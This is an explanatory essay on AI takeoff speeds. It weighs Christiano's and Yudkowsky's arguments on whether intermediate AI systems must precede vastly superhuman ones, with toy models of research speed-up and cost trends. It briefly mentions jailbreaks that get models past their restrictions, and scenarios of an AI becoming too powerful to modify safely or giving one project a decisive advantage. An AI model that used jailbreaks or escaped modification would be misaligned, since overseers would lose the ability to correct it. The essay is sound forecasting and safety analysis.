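# Would a slightly faster-than-human AI come before a vastly superhuman one, and what would that mean for a sudden takeoff?

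## What do "slightly faster than humans" and "discontinuous takeoff" mean?

Takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Nobody knows how long it would last or whether it will come at all, and forecasters have argued since at least 2008 over whether it would be gradual or sudden. Much of their dispute depends on whether an AI that advances AI research 1,000 times faster than people do alone would have to come after one that does so only twice as fast.

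Those who think a slightly faster-than-human AI would come first usually infer that people would notice it and feel its effects, so a leap from ordinary machines to overwhelming ones is unlikely. Their critics reply that this weaker system might lead for only a few weeks, or change little outside the laboratory, before a far stronger one replaces it. The French AI safety centre CeSIA illustrates the practical stakes with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model past its restrictions. Developers today find a jailbreak and patch it in the next version. In a fast takeoff, they might have to fix every jailbreak before release, because the system could become too powerful to modify safely afterwards.

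### Three meanings of "faster"

"Faster than humans" sometimes refers to thinking speed, meaning how fast one running copy of an AI works through a task. Astral Codex Ten's blog essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* quotes an extreme example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who expects a sudden takeoff. A mind running a million times as fast as a human brain would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds. In 20.9 hours, it would do as much thinking as a human brain could do in the time between Socrates's birth and Turing's death. Thinking speed is separate from quality, since a system can think quickly and still be wrong.

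The phrase can also refer to the total output of many copies. Developers can run a trained system on as many machines as they can afford, and 10,000 copies that each work at a human pace may get through as much routine work as 10,000 people. Some writers expect a sudden jump from this alone. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, a survey of arguments about artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with roughly human ability across most intellectual work) by the research project AI Impacts, responds with the example of an audio player. A new player can spread to many computers, but on each one it replaces a slightly inferior player, so the world's total capacity to play audio hardly jumps. On this view, copying can enlarge a jump that has already happened for some other reason, but it is hard to see how copying could create one.

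The remaining meaning is research speed-up, which is how many times faster AI research advances overall with AI help than without it. If work that would take human researchers two years takes one year with AI, the speed-up is two. The speed-up depends on the quality of the AI's ideas, how fast it thinks, how many copies are running, and everything researchers have to wait for.

An AI can think far faster than humans without speeding up research nearly as much. Suppose a project takes ten months, with five spent thinking and writing code and five spent waiting for experiments to run. An AI that thinks and codes 100 times faster would cut the first five months to a day or two, but the project would still take slightly more than five months, so the overall speed-up would be just under two times. The same limit applies to an AI that thinks a million times faster. Transistor density on computer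 chips used to double about every year and a half, and dividing that time by a million gives less than a minute. But as Astral Codex Ten remarks, inputs other than thought would limit progress long before doubling became that fast.

The argument about a slightly faster AI mainly concerns research speed-up. Thinking speed need not pass gradually through the human level. Computers, for example, did arithmetic faster than people almost from the start. Research progress is different because people already do research at some pace, and AI's contribution on top of that can grow from nothing. If we count a year of human research as one unit and assume, for simplicity, that human and AI contributions add up, then an AI that adds a tenth of a unit gives a speed-up of 1.1. An AI that adds one unit, as much as the people do, gives a speed-up of 2, and one that adds 999 units gives a speed-up of 1,000.

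The crossover point is the moment when AI contributes as much to progress in a field as its human workers do. The case for a gradual takeoff rests largely on the claim that progress has to pass through this point. An intermediate system is an AI that contributes about as much as humans do, or modestly more. The intermediate stage is the period when such systems are the most capable AIs.

### A break in the trend and a steep climb

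Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for AI Impacts, describes takeoff as AI's passage from having a small influence on the world to having an overwhelming one. He also sets out the philosopher Nick Bostrom's categories from *Superintelligence* (2014): a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. These categories measure only duration, so progress could be very fast and still contain no jump. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares such progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though every point is at nearly the same height as the points a millimetre away.

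A discontinuity, or a jump in the strict sense, is a single advance that lifts some measure of progress far above its past trend. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measures the size of a discontinuity in years of progress at the past rate, which is judged from a historical series. Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new invention now takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units is worth 100 years at the old rate. Five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of ten to a hundred years moderate and anything above that large.

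Computer chess provides an example of a small discontinuity. The Swedish Chess Computer Association has long rated chess programs by playing them against one another. In these ratings, AI Impacts found a jump in 2007 equal to a little over five years of earlier progress. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*, a later and more careful measurement, put the jump in 2008 and its size at four years. The association had started using faster computers at about the same time as a much stronger program appeared, and both seem to have contributed. By either measurement, the jump stood out from otherwise regular progress but fell well short of the ten-year threshold.

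The measure depends heavily on which trend the investigator extends. Katja Grace's *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020) describes the *Great Eastern*, a steamship of 1858 that weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. The ship was some 400 years ahead of a straight-line or exponential trend. But the size of British warships, which Grace used as a stand-in for ships in general, had been growing along something closer to a hyperbola, a curve that steepens towards infinity at a fixed date. The *Great Eastern* was only about 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. The same ambiguity will affect any claim about AI, because if progress is already accelerating, an advance that looks enormous beside a straight line may be roughly in line with the accelerating trend.

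AI Impacts also excludes cases in which a measure rises above zero for the first time. The first scooter of a given brand technically represents an infinite number of years of progress in scooters of that brand, but this reveals nothing about transport.

In recursive self-improvement, AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. This need not cause a discontinuity in the strict sense, though people often cite it as a source of one. AI Impacts points out that each step in such a loop would be only a little faster than the last, but growth might become so rapid so soon that people living through it could hardly tell it from a discontinuity.

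Whether progress looks sudden also depends on what observers measure. Astral Codex Ten imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, someone publishes a minor paper about an improved benchmark score. In the year it goes from 66 to 200, society is transformed. The growth rate is the same in both years, and the right graph would show no break, but the second year would still surprise most people.

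### Why a "slow" takeoff takes only years

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who thinks a gradual takeoff is more likely, defines takeoff speed by economic growth. He calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He also expects output to double over eight years before it first doubles within two. In a fast takeoff, growth might jump from 3% a year to 3,000% with no period at 30% in between.

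A takeoff that Christiano calls "slow" would still be much faster than today's growth. World output now doubles about every 25 years, which is growth of just under 3% a year. A doubling in four years requires about 19% a year, and a doubling in one year requires 100%. A world economy that doubled in eight years, then in four, then in two, then in one would meet Christiano's conditions for a slow takeoff and grow sixteenfold in 15 years. At today's pace, that growth would take a century. In Bostrom's scheme, where "slow" means decades or centuries, much of what Christiano calls slow would count as moderate.

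Kokotajlo checked how demanding the definition is by applying it to estimates of world output since prehistory. For each date, he asked how long output had taken to double and whether it had ever before doubled within four times that span. He found only two apparent exceptions, both from periods with thin records. Output doubled in the thousand years after 4000 BC without ever having doubled in 4,000 years or less before, and it probably also broke the pattern between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. All growth since 3000 BC, including the Industrial Revolution, counts as slow, so a fast takeoff in Christiano's sense would have no precedent in about 5,000 years.

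Output is a convenient measure because it combines many effects of AI into one number, but critics object that laws and slow adoption could hold it down while the technology advances quickly. Another approach is to measure what AI can do. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, the researcher Tom Davidson mainly measures takeoff from the point when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value. According to Astral Codex Ten, Davidson predicts that AI will be able to do all human jobs about three years after that point, and that significantly superhuman systems will follow within another year. He considers "slow takeoff" a misnomer for such a path.

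### Origins of the debate

The idea goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity could also design better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion." In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the question on a blog. Hanson expected a transition like the agricultural and industrial revolutions, with many inventions building on one another over decades or longer. Yudkowsky thought it might take from a few hours to a few years, depending on when one starts counting. Bostrom's 2014 book brought these questions to a much wider public, along with the worry that a sudden takeoff could give one project a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all others.

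Two 2018 essays gave the gradual view its current form, one by Christiano and the other a survey by Katja Grace for AI Impacts. Grace reviewed the arguments for a large discontinuity near AGI and found none convincing enough to raise its likelihood above the very low rate for technologies in general, though she considered the question open. Neither side was completely certain. According to Astral Codex Ten, Christiano still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three after he and Yudkowsky debated it in 2021.

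In that exchange (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), much of the disagreement was about timing and impact rather than which AI would come first. Christiano had written that an AI only passably good at improving itself would come before one that excels at it. Yudkowsky could accept that order, but he objected that the gap might be a month, or even an hour, while Christiano's conclusion required years. He also doubted that the earlier system would affect the world much, and expected economic growth to stay at around 5% a year until a far more capable AI brought everything to an end.

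A yes to the opening question therefore answers only the first of three separate questions. The first is whether an AI that doubles the pace of research has to come before one that multiplies it by 1,000. The second is how long the AI that doubles the pace would remain the best available. The third is whether it would change the world, visibly and on a large scale, before its successor arrived.

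## Why might a slightly faster AI have to come first?

Christiano starts from an ordinary observation about inventions: a mediocre version is usually easier to make than an excellent one. He concludes that a slightly weaker AI will come before any AI powerful enough to overwhelm the world, and that the weaker one will already have changed the world a great deal. He set out this argument in *Takeoff speeds*. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) contains Yudkowsky's comments on the essay, section by section, and the debate that followed. The argument needs three premises:

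1. A slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the best version, so people will be able to build it sooner.
2. People will build the worse version as soon as they can, because it pays.
3. The worse version will have almost as much effect as the best one.

If all three are true, an overwhelmingly powerful AI will arrive in a world that weaker AI is already changing fast. If the third is false, the weaker AI might still come first, but hardly anyone outside the laboratory would notice.

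### Easier, profitable and nearly as good

Weaker AI is almost certainly easier to build. Developers can train a smaller model for less money, and Christiano observes that models improve continuously as developers scale them up. An AI could also be intelligent enough to do part of an AI research project, such as two-thirds of it, but not the rest. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a laboratory where interns do much of the work but still need a brilliant professor to solve some of the problems.

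Christiano argues that people would build the weaker system first because investors would have good reason to fund it. Suppose a company can raise $10 billion to train an AI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, someone could have raised $5 billion for an AI that would only transform the world, and then collected six months of enormous profits. He applies the same reasoning to war. If the stronger AI would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, a rival could have spent less on a weaker AI earlier, gained a large military advantage and used it to seize the owner's project. Both examples assume that half the money buys something nearly as useful, so the case for early investment depends partly on the claim about effects.

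A new kind of AI will cause a jump if nobody builds one until it can already do something momentous. If people build it while it is still weak, its importance can grow in small steps. In the 2021 debate, Christiano said that developers usually build the first version somewhat before it would be a very big deal. His example was Codex, a code-writing model from the AI company OpenAI, which he thought was a far better demonstration than anything before it but not yet useful. He expected gradually better coding assistants to speed up programming very significantly before any takeoff was complete.

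The claim that a slightly worse AI would have almost as much effect is the most contested of the three. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano says that the basic argument has a great historical record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* roughly estimates that the weapons took four years to make and another four to substantially overtake conventional explosives. The wider economy was then doubling about every 20 years. But the same post estimates that a four-year lead would have given a country a decisive strategic advantage, so a few years of intermediate technology may not be enough to keep rivals level.

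Other writers have suggested many specific reasons to expect a jump, and Christiano answers most of them by asking what a slightly weaker AI would do in the same situation. One suggestion is that very capable AI will spread through the economy much faster than today's AI, because it can handle its own installation and training. He replies that AI of intermediate ability would take an intermediate time to spread. Another is that output will leap when a process no longer has to wait for its last human worker. He thinks people will be adding only a little by that stage. Astral Codex Ten explains this in terms of the human hours needed for each research breakthrough. As AI improves, that number will pass through something like 0.001 hours before it reaches zero, so removing the last thousandth of an hour will make little difference.

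Christiano thinks the first AI systems to cross a "universality threshold" would be weak or slow, and would improve from there. A system crosses this threshold when it can go on learning by itself until it reaches any level of ability. Some people instead expect a jump at this threshold, and they tend to picture early AI as an impaired human whose impairment gradually shrinks to nothing. Christiano thinks this picture is wrong because developers try to make each system as useful as possible. If universality is extremely useful, they will accept higher costs or lower speed to get it early.

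He similarly claims that a passable self-improver would come before an excellent one. If a system could go from roughly human ability to overwhelming power in a day, an earlier system could have done it in a month and would have started the runaway growth first.

These replies make a much stronger case for the order of events than for the time between them. In the last example, Christiano says the earlier system would have existed "years" before, but the reasoning about weaker versions doesn't establish that figure or rule out Yudkowsky's month or hour. To estimate the gap, Christiano needs an argument about how fast AI will be improving when it catches up with human researchers.

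### Overtaking at an ordinary pace

Christiano puts the crossover point in AI research at the point where AI doubles the speed of the entire field. Yudkowsky asked whether it would count if AI helped design a chip that let people write a two-month research paper in one month. Christiano said it would if the whole field moved twice as fast as a result.

He then asked why AI should overtake human researchers only when it can double its own ability every ten seconds. We would naturally expect it to overtake them when it is about as fast as they are, which might mean a doubling time of around a year. He compared this with human prehistory, when culture (skills that people learn from one another) took over from genetic evolution as the main source of new abilities. This happened when culture was as fast as evolution, and nobody would predict that it had to become infinitely fast first.

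As before, in a simple model of this, human researchers contribute one unit of progress a year and AI's contribution adds to theirs. AI contributes a sixteenth of a unit in year 0, and that amount doubles every year.

| Year | AI's contribution | Total research speed (humans alone = 1) | Rise over the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/16 | 1.06 | |
| 1 | 1/8 | 1.13 | 6% |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1.25 | 11% |
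| 3 | 1/2 | 1.5 | 20% |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 33% |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 50% |
| 6 | 4 | 5 | 67% |
| 7 | 8 | 9 | 80% |
| 8 | 16 | 17 | 89% |

AI's contribution doubles at a steady rate, but the field as a whole does not speed up steadily. In the early years, the constant human contribution makes up most of the total, so the growth of the AI part is hard to see. Around the crossover in year 4, the AI part becomes large enough that its doublings make the total climb much more steeply. Christiano expects a fairly rapid change of slope like this. Someone watching only the total might feel that something had suddenly happened in year 5 or 6, even though AI's contribution was still doubling at the same rate.

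Going from 2 times the human pace to 10 times takes a little over three years in this model, because AI's contribution has to rise from one unit to nine, which is about 3.2 doublings. For the same increase to happen in a week, AI's contribution would have to double about every 2.2 days.

If AI's contribution to research doubled every ten seconds, an AI that contributed a millionth as much as all human researchers would equal them after 20 doublings, or a little over three minutes. A forecaster who expects AI to be doubling that fast when it matches human researchers must therefore believe either that it will contribute practically nothing until a few minutes earlier, or that its growth will speed up enormously just before it catches up.

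The second possibility is hard to reconcile with the fact that, until the crossover, people do most of the work of improving AI, so their pace largely determines how fast it improves. Suppose people alone would double AI's ability in a year, and extra research effort brings a proportional gain in speed. At the crossover, research runs at twice the human pace, so the next doubling takes six months. Ten-second doublings could come only after many further steps. Christiano mentioned a similar sequence in the debate, in which research might become twice as fast, then twice as fast again after six months, and again after three more. The yearly doublings in the table leave out this feedback, so they probably make the intermediate stage look too long.

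All of this assumes that we can measure the speed of AI research. Yudkowsky doubted it, and asked what would go on the vertical axis of the graph. Christiano suggested tracking how quickly the computation needed for a given task falls, or how quickly results improve when spending stays the same. Yudkowsky thought the first measure would be interesting but saw no obvious link to anything important. Without an agreed measure, it is harder to tell when the crossover has happened or to use the current rate of progress to predict what comes next, though this does not show that AI would skip the crossover.

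### What continuity does and does not prove

If AI progress is continuous, a slightly faster-than-human AI must come before a vastly superhuman one. A quantity that changes continuously passes through every value between its start and its end, a result known as the intermediate value theorem. So if the research speedup from AI grows continuously from nothing to a thousandfold, it must pass through twofold and threefold along the way.

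The theorem sets no minimum on the time spent at any level. In the simple model, going from 2 to 10 times the human pace always takes about 3.2 doublings of AI's contribution. That is about 19 months if each doubling takes six months, about three months if each takes one month, and 32 seconds if each takes ten seconds. All these paths are continuous and pass through the same levels in the same order, but only the slower ones would give people time to react.

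The AI that people actually build also improves less continuously than the AI they could build, because developers release it in separate versions. Suppose developers in the model released a new system only once every eight years. Research would run at 1.06 times the human pace until year 8 and then at 17 times. Developers could have built an AI that doubled the pace, but they wouldn't have done so. Even if what people could build improves continuously, an intermediate system will exist only if someone builds it, which is why Christiano needs the premise about profit. He expects usefulness to rise more or less smoothly, in steps whose size depends on arbitrary decisions about when to release a product.

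Besides continuity, a long intermediate stage requires other premises, most importantly that people are already investing heavily. When a field has little money, a single rich newcomer can advance it a long way at once. Suppose AI's contribution in the model rises in proportion to spending. If developers in year 4 could increase their spending sixteenfold, research would go from 2 times the human pace to 17 times as soon as they put the money to use. If they were already spending nearly all they could, they couldn't make that jump.

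Christiano explains AlphaGo along these lines. The program, built by Google's AI company DeepMind, played the board game Go far better than its predecessors. He attributes the advance to a large laboratory taking over from individual programmers, and estimates that it equaled a few years of ordinary progress. He expects annual spending on AI research to grow from around $10 billion in 2021, by his estimate, to something like trillions of dollars before a takeoff. At that level, he thinks, a newcomer could not pull far ahead as easily. But he conceded that he would move closer to Yudkowsky's view if total spending on such research in all of history were only $100 billion and people then spent $1 trillion in a single year.

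Heavy total spending can still leave gaps if no competitors are pursuing the approach that eventually works. Yudkowsky pointed out that Christiano's picture leaves no room for a valuable secret, such as a path to powerful AI on which one group could spend $1 billion before anyone else had spent $100 million. Christiano accepts that a new competitor with a faster rate of progress can sometimes produce a very large gain, but he bets that it will usually appear while its technology is still slightly worse than the leader's, so that observers can watch it catch up. He could be wrong even in a rich industry if the competitor works in secret, because outsiders would see nothing until the new system was already far ahead.

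A given increase in research must also keep producing a roughly similar improvement in AI, with no threshold beyond which a small change produces an enormous gain. Yudkowsky expects such thresholds, partly by analogy with nuclear chain reactions. Astral Codex Ten thinks the burden of proof lies with him. It argues that a traveller who has crossed a thousand miles of gently sloping plateau, with perhaps three cliffs, would need quite a lot of evidence to believe that the biggest cliff lies a mile ahead. This is a reasonable starting point, but past progress is only weak evidence if AI is about to start doing AI research, since no earlier field of research has been carried out by its own products.

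### A jump caused by restraint

Christiano thinks takeoff could be sudden even if AI itself improves smoothly. He considers this very likely if people are at first unable or unwilling to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to its ability, and then one day start using it. A law might forbid it, for example, or companies might not trust AI with their most valuable code. In the simple model, suppose AI keeps improving on schedule but researchers don't use it until year 8. Research would run at the ordinary human pace for eight years and then become 17 times faster almost overnight, skipping the speeds in between even though the intermediate AI systems had existed.

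Yudkowsky asked what would happen if a human gatekeeper, such as a journal editor, always held the field back. Christiano answered that research would then never reach twice its old speed and his prediction would be wrong. A sudden jump requires an obstacle that stays in place while AI becomes much more capable and then disappears. A rule meant to slow AI research could cause such a jump if it restricted only the use of AI, let development continue, and later collapsed under competitive pressure.

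The argument depends on so many conditions that Christiano's one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff, reported by Astral Codex Ten in 2022, is less surprising. Modest doubts about each condition add up quickly. If heavy investment, competition and steady returns each had an independent 87% chance of holding, all three would hold only about two times in three. This calculation is only an illustration, as Christiano did not derive his figure from a list of premises.

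## Could the first human-level AI already think much faster than people?

Computer hardware might let AI's contribution to research start large, whereas the case for an intermediate system assumes that it starts small and grows. According to *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading guide to one chapter of Bostrom's book, electronic components are about ten million times faster than neurons and could exchange signals about two million times faster. Developers can also copy software. The first AI to reason as well as a good researcher might therefore run thousands of times faster than one, or exist in thousands of copies within a day. Research could then go from roughly the human pace to many times that pace without any system that only doubled it.

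### A mind on fast chips

Bostrom calls a mind that does what a human mind can do, only faster, a "speed superintelligence." In *On the potential of superfast minds*, Milan (2024) quotes his example of a simulated human brain that runs 10,000 times as fast as a biological one. The simulated brain could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. Four hours at that speed would equal about four and a half years of uninterrupted human thought.

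In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky imagines a developer who puts together the parts of a general intelligence and finds that it works. The developer then uses 100 times as many chips to make its brain 100 times as large, and some of its thoughts run 10,000 times as fast. The system now has substantially more brainpower than people spent on designing it, so it can design a much smarter successor.

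Speed only has this effect if the thoughts are good enough. A chess beginner with a week for each move would still lose to a grandmaster. But developers can partly convert speed into quality. Reasoning models write out long chains of steps before they answer, and longer reasoning often gives a better answer. Such a model may write each sentence faster than any person could and still take a long time to answer a hard question.

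This trade fits Christiano's view that developers will accept a slow or expensive system if it lets them have a general one sooner. He told Yudkowsky that people can do almost any task with a lot of computation before they can do it with less. On this view, the first AI to match a good researcher might take a week to do a day's work, or cost ten times a researcher's salary, and a faster, cheaper version would come later.

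Developers seem willing to pay heavily for ability before it becomes cheap. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 model achieved its best result on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI spent about $3,000 on each puzzle. The paper also found that the cost of running the leading models on standard tests was rising between threefold and eighteenfold a year. On GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science questions, roughly half the measured progress was associated with higher spending.

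However, developers can't always get an ability early by running an existing model for longer. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, says that more reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) has let models do tasks they previously could not do with any amount of computation at run time. Developers who wanted those abilities sooner would have had to pay for more training. The resulting system might have been affordable to run from the start, without a slow and expensive version coming first, though Epoch adds that the new tasks often take more steps, which still cost money.

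### A cluster full of copies

AI Impacts distinguishes three uses of computing power in AI development: searching for a good design, training a system and running it. People tend to think that each needs far more computation than the next. If so, a developer with enough hardware to find and train a human-level AI could immediately run many copies of it. For example, if training used 100,000 chips and one copy needed ten to work at a human pace, the developer could run 10,000 copies as soon as training ended, without buying more chips.

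AI Impacts replies, as in its audio player example, that each new copy replaces a copy of something slightly worse. If the same chips had been running 10,000 copies of a model that did 90% as much useful work, switching to the new model would raise total output by only 11%. But if the older model could not do the job at all, the new copies would add a whole workforce overnight. The reply therefore works only if quality improves gradually.

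AI companies could run very large numbers of copies of their models before any copy could do a whole job. In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) estimated that OpenAI had enough computing power for tens of millions of digital workers, though only on a narrow set of tasks. In October 2026, Jason Li and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI wrote that the hardware now under construction could support more AI agents than the United States has workers. A huge population of AI workers is therefore unlikely to appear suddenly when AI reaches human level, but any sudden gain in capability would apply to every copy.

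Developers may also have other uses for their chips. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* disputes the common assumption that a developer would train a digital researcher on a large cluster and then run millions of copies on it. Digital researchers need computing power for their experiments, and a chip running a copy can't be used for an experiment.

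According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025. Taking over all the rest would have given them only about three to five times as much. A thousandfold increase in copies would therefore have to come mainly from the difference between the computing power needed to train a system and to run it, or from reducing the computing power each copy needs.

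Running more copies of an AI also speeds up work less reliably than making it think faster. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person who worked ten times as fast would find it in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching in parallel would find it only a bit sooner than one.

Science may have a similar problem. In the discussion below the guide, a commenter called PhilGoetz informally estimated that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists grew enormously. He blamed the scientific community's limited capacity to notice and absorb new work. Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. If limited attention is the cause, extra copies of an AI might add little unless they also organise research better. Extra copies would help if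 the remaining problems are harder, but each additional copy would help less.

### The last missing skill

An AI can replace a person in a job only when it is good enough at every skill the job requires. By then, it will probably be far better than people at some of those skills. AI Impacts gives the example of self-driving cars, which might be much better than people at noticing bicycles by the time they are safe enough to drive in all conditions. Bicycle safety could then jump when these cars become common.

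Yudkowsky thinks the first general AI could have a similar advantage. He finds it plausible that AI will become general while it is still less sophisticated than a chimpanzee's brain. But an AI that is starting to think deeply might already write code as well as Codex and do precise arithmetic, which our ancestors could not do at the same stage.

An example shows how large the resulting jump might be. Suppose a research project has ten stages that each take a person ten days, with no waiting for experiments. AI can finish any stage it has the skill for 100 times faster, in a tenth of a day, and people do the rest.

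| Stages AI can do | Length of project (days) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 |
| 5 | 50.5 | 2 |
| 8 | 20.8 | 4.8 |
| 9 | 10.9 | 9.2 |
| 10 | 1 | 100 |

The project speeds up modestly at first, doubling its pace when AI can do half the stages, long before AI can do the whole project. But when AI gains the last skill it needs, the project becomes 11 times faster in one step, because people were taking up almost all the remaining time.

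AI Impacts replies that technology usually complements people before it replaces them. For example, drivers already use computers to navigate, so self-driving cars will not suddenly improve navigation. But it admits that this does not apply to every skill. If a computer is fast but cannot drive safely, its speed does not help a human driver. Similarly, if only a person can do the last of the project's ten stages, that stage still takes ten days, however fast AI finishes the other nine.

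The jump would be smaller if AI gained the last skill in parts. If AI first cut the final human stage from ten days to five, the speed-up would be 17, and if it then cut that stage to one day, the speed-up would be 53. Christiano expects something like this, since he thinks people will be adding only a little by the time AI replaces them. The disagreement is therefore about whether AI can do part of the hardest stage, or whether that stage depends on a single ability that AI either has or lacks.

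Current AI does have uneven skills. In November 2026, Epoch AI published a test of six models on real tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch would expect of an employee, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored highest on its general index of AI capabilities. Models can evidently lead on a broad range of tests and still lack something that an ordinary job requires. A late jump is therefore possible, although the missing abilities could also improve one at a time.

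### How quickly a costly ability becomes cheap

If the first human-level AI is expensive, developers won't be able to afford to run many copies at first. How long that lasts depends on how fast the cost of running AI with the same ability falls, and estimates of that rate differ enormously.

Epoch AI tracked the price of matching scores that leading models had reached on six benchmarks. The price per token (a short piece of text) fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the score. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 per year. The fastest declines were the most recent, and Epoch was less sure they would last.

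Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of completing a whole benchmark fell by a factor of five to ten a year between April 2024 and November 2025. They measured this instead of the price per token because a newer model can be cheaper per token but use many more tokens. They attribute roughly a threefold yearly fall to better algorithms and the rest to cheaper hardware and stronger competition. The algorithmic part is uncertain, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives it a 90% confidence interval of 1.54 to 6.75 times a year. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that prices overall were falling by a factor of 13 a year.

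In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) estimates a much slower decline of about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with no decline in the last six months. Part of the difference is that Zhu's index covers models across the whole market, while the other estimates mostly follow the cheapest model that reaches a given score. The cheapest adequate model is the better guide for a developer who wants to run as many copies as possible.

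Zhu's work still gives reasons to be cautious about the faster estimates. When Zhu removed six benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data, the ranking of models hardly changed, but the estimated price decline shrank considerably under two of the three methods. Zhu also could not establish that the price of a completed task had fallen at all. But that test covered only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch's cost frontier, so it cannot refute Epoch's figure.

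The best models do not necessarily get cheaper, because developers keep using the savings to make them more capable. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that prices halved every 1.1 years for the cheapest class of models and every 1.55 years for the middle class, but showed almost no steady trend for flagship models.

If the first AI that can do a researcher's job costs ten times as much as the researcher, its cost must fall by a factor of 100 to reach a tenth of the researcher's.

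| Yearly fall in cost | Time from ten times the human cost to a tenth of it |
|---|---|
| 40% | 9 years |
| 5 times | 2.9 years |
| 10 times | 2 years |
| 13 times | 1.8 years |
| 50 times | 1.2 years |

AI would cost the same as a person halfway through each period. Even if the cost fell 50-fold a year, there would be about 14 months between an expensive artificial researcher and a cheap one. These rates come from a time when people still did most of the research, though, and AI that helped improve algorithms could shorten the gap.

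The calculation also assumes that AI starts out expensive, but recent evidence suggests otherwise. Epoch AI estimated that an hour of debugging by a software engineer costs $50 to $100, while GPT-5 could do the same task for $1 to $10. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, looked at tasks so long that the leading models complete them only half the time. The models did these tasks for about 3% of the human cost, and that share had not risen as models became more capable. If the first artificial researcher also costs 3% as much as a person, it will already be cheaper than the AI at the end of any period in the table.

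Unreliability takes away much of this advantage. At a 50% success rate, a developer needs two attempts on average for each success, which raises the cost from 3% to 6% of what a person would cost. A person also has to check which attempts worked. If each check takes a tenth as long as doing the task, two checks add another 20%, for a total of 26%. The AI then costs about a quarter as much as a person, and cheaper chips would barely help because most of the remaining cost is human labour. An AI that starts at this price could still go through an intermediate stage, but how long that stage lasted would depend mainly on how gradually the AI became reliable enough to work without a person checking it.

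## Could the intermediate systems exist and change little?

An AI that still needs people to check its work could be an intermediate system and yet change little outside the company that built it. Yudkowsky expects something like this. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, he predicts that people will always be able to look back and find weaker systems that came before the decisive one, but he thinks a precursor with 95% of the technology need not have 95% of the impact, or even 10%.

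Yudkowsky describes possible histories in which the precursor exists but hardly matters, without claiming to know how AI will develop. One such history is enough to show that a nearly finished technology can have much less effect than the finished one. Whether such a history is likely depends on what would hold the precursor back.

### One missing insight

Suppose a powerful AI needs 20 insights and an earlier system has 19 of them. If each insight adds an equal amount, the earlier system is 5% worse. If each one multiplies performance by 1.5, the earlier system is a third worse. If nothing works until all 20 are in place, the earlier system is useless. Yudkowsky compares the last case to an AI project that only starts working once its researchers learn about batch normalisation, a technique that makes neural networks easier to train.

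He also finds no business examples that support Christiano. No earlier company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has a tenth of Amazon's market value. No digital currency with nearly all of Bitcoin's ideas handled a tenth as many transactions a year before it. But these examples are weaker than they look, because buyers and sellers gather where others already are, so a leading marketplace can take almost all the business from a rival that is nearly as good. We can't infer from the rival's small share how useful it would have been without the leader, and Christiano's argument is about a time before the stronger AI exists.

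Christiano agrees that a single trick can transform an individual project. He doubts that this often happens to the best system in a field, because the leading projects have already made the easy improvements. He compares the value of a result with what the research cost, and is surprised when the value is far higher. A tenfold return would not surprise him, though, in a case that someone had picked because it worked well. Yudkowsky suggested AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, as a prototype that had suddenly become important. Christiano guessed that its value was fairly small, but admitted that he knew little about its uses.

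AI Impacts considers whether intelligence might rest on one simple algorithm, and whether the precursors of AGI might be as useless as half a word processor. It replies to the first possibility that people have invented many simple things, yet large discontinuities have remained rare. That is a sensible starting point, but the evidence comes from measures that people were already tracking. Yudkowsky allows that the decisive technology might at first bring no big jump on existing tasks and instead do well on tasks that few people cared about, so someone watching the usual benchmarks could miss it.

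An insight can also determine which system gets funded. Yudkowsky points out that the slightly worse system's results may not persuade a board to spend $100 million on a larger version. That system would then remain a small prototype, and the next design would be both better and far bigger. This becomes less likely once companies routinely scale up anything that looks promising.

### An ability that falls just short

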